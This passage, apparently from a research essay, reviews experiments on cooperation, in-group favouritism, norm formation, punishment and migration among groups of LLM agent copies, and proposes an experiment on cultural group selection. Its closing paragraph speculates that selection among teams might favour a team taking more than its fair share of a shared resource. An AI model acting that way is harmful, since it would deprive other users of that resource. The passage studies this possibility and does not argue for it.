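| Cogito 14B | 50% | 59% | 55% |

The combined version produced the most cooperation in two of the three models. The third, Cogito, cooperated most when it played only against the other team. Cogito also did worst on questions about the rules and the state of the game, so it may not have understood the game.

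No selection took place, because no team reproduced. The winning team gained nothing, the losing team carried on as before, and no later team inherited either team's strategies. The higher cooperation was a response by the existing agents.

The response may have little to do with rivalry, since the prompts also set different goals. Agents without teams were told to get the highest personal score, those playing only against the other team were told to get the highest group score, and those in the combined version were told to get both. Two teammates who cooperated earned their team six points per round. If one of them defected, the team earned five, and if both did, it earned two. These payoffs alone give an agent told to raise its team's score a reason to cooperate with a teammate. Most of the increase came from matches between teammates, which fits this explanation.

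Copies in the combined version were also more likely to cooperate on the first move, before they knew who their opponent was. In that version, two of an agent's five possible opponents were its own teammates, whereas none were in the version with matches only against the other team. The extra cooperation may therefore reflect the chance of meeting a teammate rather than a general willingness to trust strangers.

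In a later experiment by some of the same researchers, a stated group goal led agents to help each other without any rival team. *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) gave five agents, each running a different small model, a supply of energy that they used up by generating text. Agents earned more by answering exam questions, and one that ran out shut down until another donated to it. The agents could not reproduce. When the prompt told them to maximize the whole group's energy instead of their own, they started donating to restart others, and some shut themselves down by doing so.

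To find out whether rivalry matters, researchers would have to keep the goal the same in every version and change only whether a second team exists.

### What keeps groups of copies different?

Groups of people stay different partly because newcomers conform to what they find. Chen (2026), in *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, tested whether AI agents do anything similar. Each society in the experiment had eight copies of one model, divided into two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. The copies divided points among themselves for ten rounds. Each copy then made several separate decisions about how to split ten points between a member of its own group, a member of the other group and itself. Chen ran about 4,400 of these societies with 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models.

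Once agents had to give up something of their own to give to others, the group's name alone typically added only about two points of favouritism. What the agents had seen in earlier rounds added between 3.5 and 8 points in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. To find out why, Chen replaced the earlier rounds with invented ones. Agents showed almost no favouritism after seeing everyone split points equally, and in all 15 models they favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so.

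An individual's record could override the group's. When a member of the agent's own group had always been stingy and a member of the other group had been generous, 11 of the 15 models gave more to the outsider, while the four smallest still favored their own group.

So two groups of copies with different histories can have different norms, and each group's members will tend to follow what they have seen. This would help keep the groups different, but it isn't yet evidence of conformist transmission in the strict sense. Each invented history showed one consistent norm, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent that saw 60% of its group do something would do it more than 60% of the time.

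Conformity can't create differences between groups, either; someone or something has to make the groups differ first. In the societies with real histories, GPT-6 Astra split points equally in 590 of 592 replies. Every copy opened with an equal split, saw the others do the same and carried on. When Chen gave Astra an invented history in which both groups favoured themselves, it showed 5.6 points of favouritism. The model could have supported different norms in different groups, but identical copies starting from identical prompts all settled on the same norm.

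Claude Opus 5.5 was unusual because it conformed in only one direction. It copied favouritism towards the other group but showed hardly any towards its own, even when it had observed that norm. A norm learned in training can evidently limit which local norms a group of copies is able to adopt.

Chance could produce some of the initial differences between groups. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus* (2026), agents in a network tried to match their neighbours' choices. Half the runs had three or fewer conventions left within about 200 rounds, but only a minority had settled on one. Local conventions can therefore coexist for some time. However, following these conventions doesn't disadvantage an agent, so they don't pose the problem that group selection is meant to solve.

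Groups can also make their own rules. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, had agents share a simulated lake. The agents had to catch enough fish to live on without emptying the lake, and they weren't told exactly how their catch affected the stock. After each round, every agent proposed a short rule, all of them voted, and everyone received the winning rule. Agents could also see how well others had done and imitate them. The researchers removed rule-making, imitation or both, and measured how long the groups lasted, up to 50 rounds.

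Groups with neither imitation nor voting lasted an average of 16.2 rounds. Imitation alone raised this only to 17.6, but voting alone raised it to 27.1. Groups that started with selfish norms and had voting but not imitation lasted 38.2 rounds on average, sometimes longer than groups with both. Agents that imitated whoever had caught the most were presumably imitating those who overfished, much as users in Willis and colleagues' large groups imitated the selfish.

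A vote quickly reduces variation within a group because everyone receives the same rule. If several groups voted for different rules, most of the variation would lie between them. But Gupta and colleagues studied one group at a time, and their results suggest that groups running the same model might not stay very different. When fish were plentiful, groups running GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4 lasted about 30 rounds almost regardless of whether they started with altruistic or selfish norms. The experiment better supports the rival view that groups can design useful norms for themselves, as the fishers of Alanya did, without competing with other groups.

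Punishment seems to do much less to sustain cooperation among copies than among people. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), the option to pay to punish others raised people's final contributions to a common pot by about 12 tokens, but lowered contributions in groups of AI agents by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. Punished agents didn't retaliate in the next round as people often do, which suggests that they hardly reacted to punishment. If that holds more widely, groups of copies lack the mechanism that, in the theory for humans, keeps norms stable when they require personal sacrifice, though an operator can get the same effect by deleting agents that break a rule.

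### Would copies move to a better group?

People can spread a group's norms by moving to it. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven copies of a model choose between two groups in each of 15 rounds. Both groups played a public goods game, but in one, members could also spend a token to give another member one token or take three away.

In the human experiment that this one follows, people were reluctant to join the group with sanctions at first, but about 93% had joined by the end. Llama 3.3, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 chose it at least 97% of the time. They contributed a lot and almost never punished anyone, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. OpenAI's o1-mini, a model trained to reason at length before answering, chose the group with sanctions only 28% of the time and contributed an average of 5.4 tokens out of 20. *In Search of Machine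 Normativity* notes that the prompt called the task a public goods game, which a model would probably recognise from its training data.

Copies can thus choose between sets of rules. But the researchers wrote both sets, and neither group had norms of its own that a newcomer could learn.

Chen tested something closer to human migration. Three groups of four agents had very unequal wealth, and Chen offered each agent a free move to another group, letting it keep what it owned. No agents accepted in eight of the 15 OpenAI models, and at most 10% did in six others. Agents in the poorest group mostly said they stayed because their fellow members had been good to them. An invitation from the richest other group attracted nearly all GPT-4o agents but at most 3% of agents in six of the newer models.

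Bad treatment was far more effective at making agents leave. In 14 of the 15 models, 92% to 100% of agents gave up three points out of ten to leave after two members of their own group had victimized them and the rest had gone along with it. Agents that changed groups then favoured strangers from the new group over strangers from the old one. So migration among copies might weaken groups that abuse their members, but there is little sign that it would enlarge groups that do well. The groups' wealth was also random, so even if many agents had joined the rich group, they would not have been choosing norms that made it rich.

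### Replacement, imitation and the missing experiment

Replacement is the part of cultural group selection that has the best working counterpart among groups of copies. An operator can shut down one team and start a duplicate of another with all its files, and programs such as EvoMAS already generate new teams from old ones. Replacement could also happen much faster than the 500 to 1,000 years estimated for New Guinea. Suppose a company runs 20 teams and replaces the worst two each month with copies of the best two. A norm that starts in two teams could reach all 20 in nine months if teams with the norm always did better than those without it.

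Individual agents can imitate one another, but in large groups imitation has mostly spread selfishness. No experiment has shown one team of copies adopting another team's norms because that team was more successful. Migration between groups is technically easy, but agents seldom move to a more successful group.

Even replacement is unproven for norms that help the team but harm individual members, which is the case that matters most to the theory. In engineering projects like EvoMAS, teammates work towards one result, so there are no competing interests for group selection to overcome.

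The missing experiment would follow many lasting teams of copies over many generations. All would run the same model and receive the same goal, with no mention of rival teams, but each team would have its own notes. Members would repeatedly choose between improving their own score and improving the team's. In one condition, the researchers would replace the lowest-scoring team with a copy of the highest-scoring one. In another, they would copy the notes of the highest-scoring individuals, whichever team they belonged to. A neutral control, like the one Pilgrim and colleagues used in their market, would copy teams at random to show whether the model tends to make notes more or less cooperative as it rewrites them. Measuring F_ST in every generation would show whether the teams stayed different enough for selection between them to work.

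The researchers would also need to test different ways of forming new teams. *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) simulated groups that split and die out, and found that cooperation rose when groups divided their members more randomly, because the resulting groups differed more from one another. For copies, the researchers could compare new teams that inherit all of a parent team's notes with teams that inherit only one member's notes.

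They should also give the teams a shared resource, such as the overloaded online service in Willis and colleagues' example. According to the theory tested in *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026), groups evolve rules that protect a resource when selection acts mainly at a higher level than the conflict over it. Selection among teams could therefore make members considerate of their teammates without protecting a resource that all the teams use. It might even favour the team whose members cooperated best to take more than the team's fair share.
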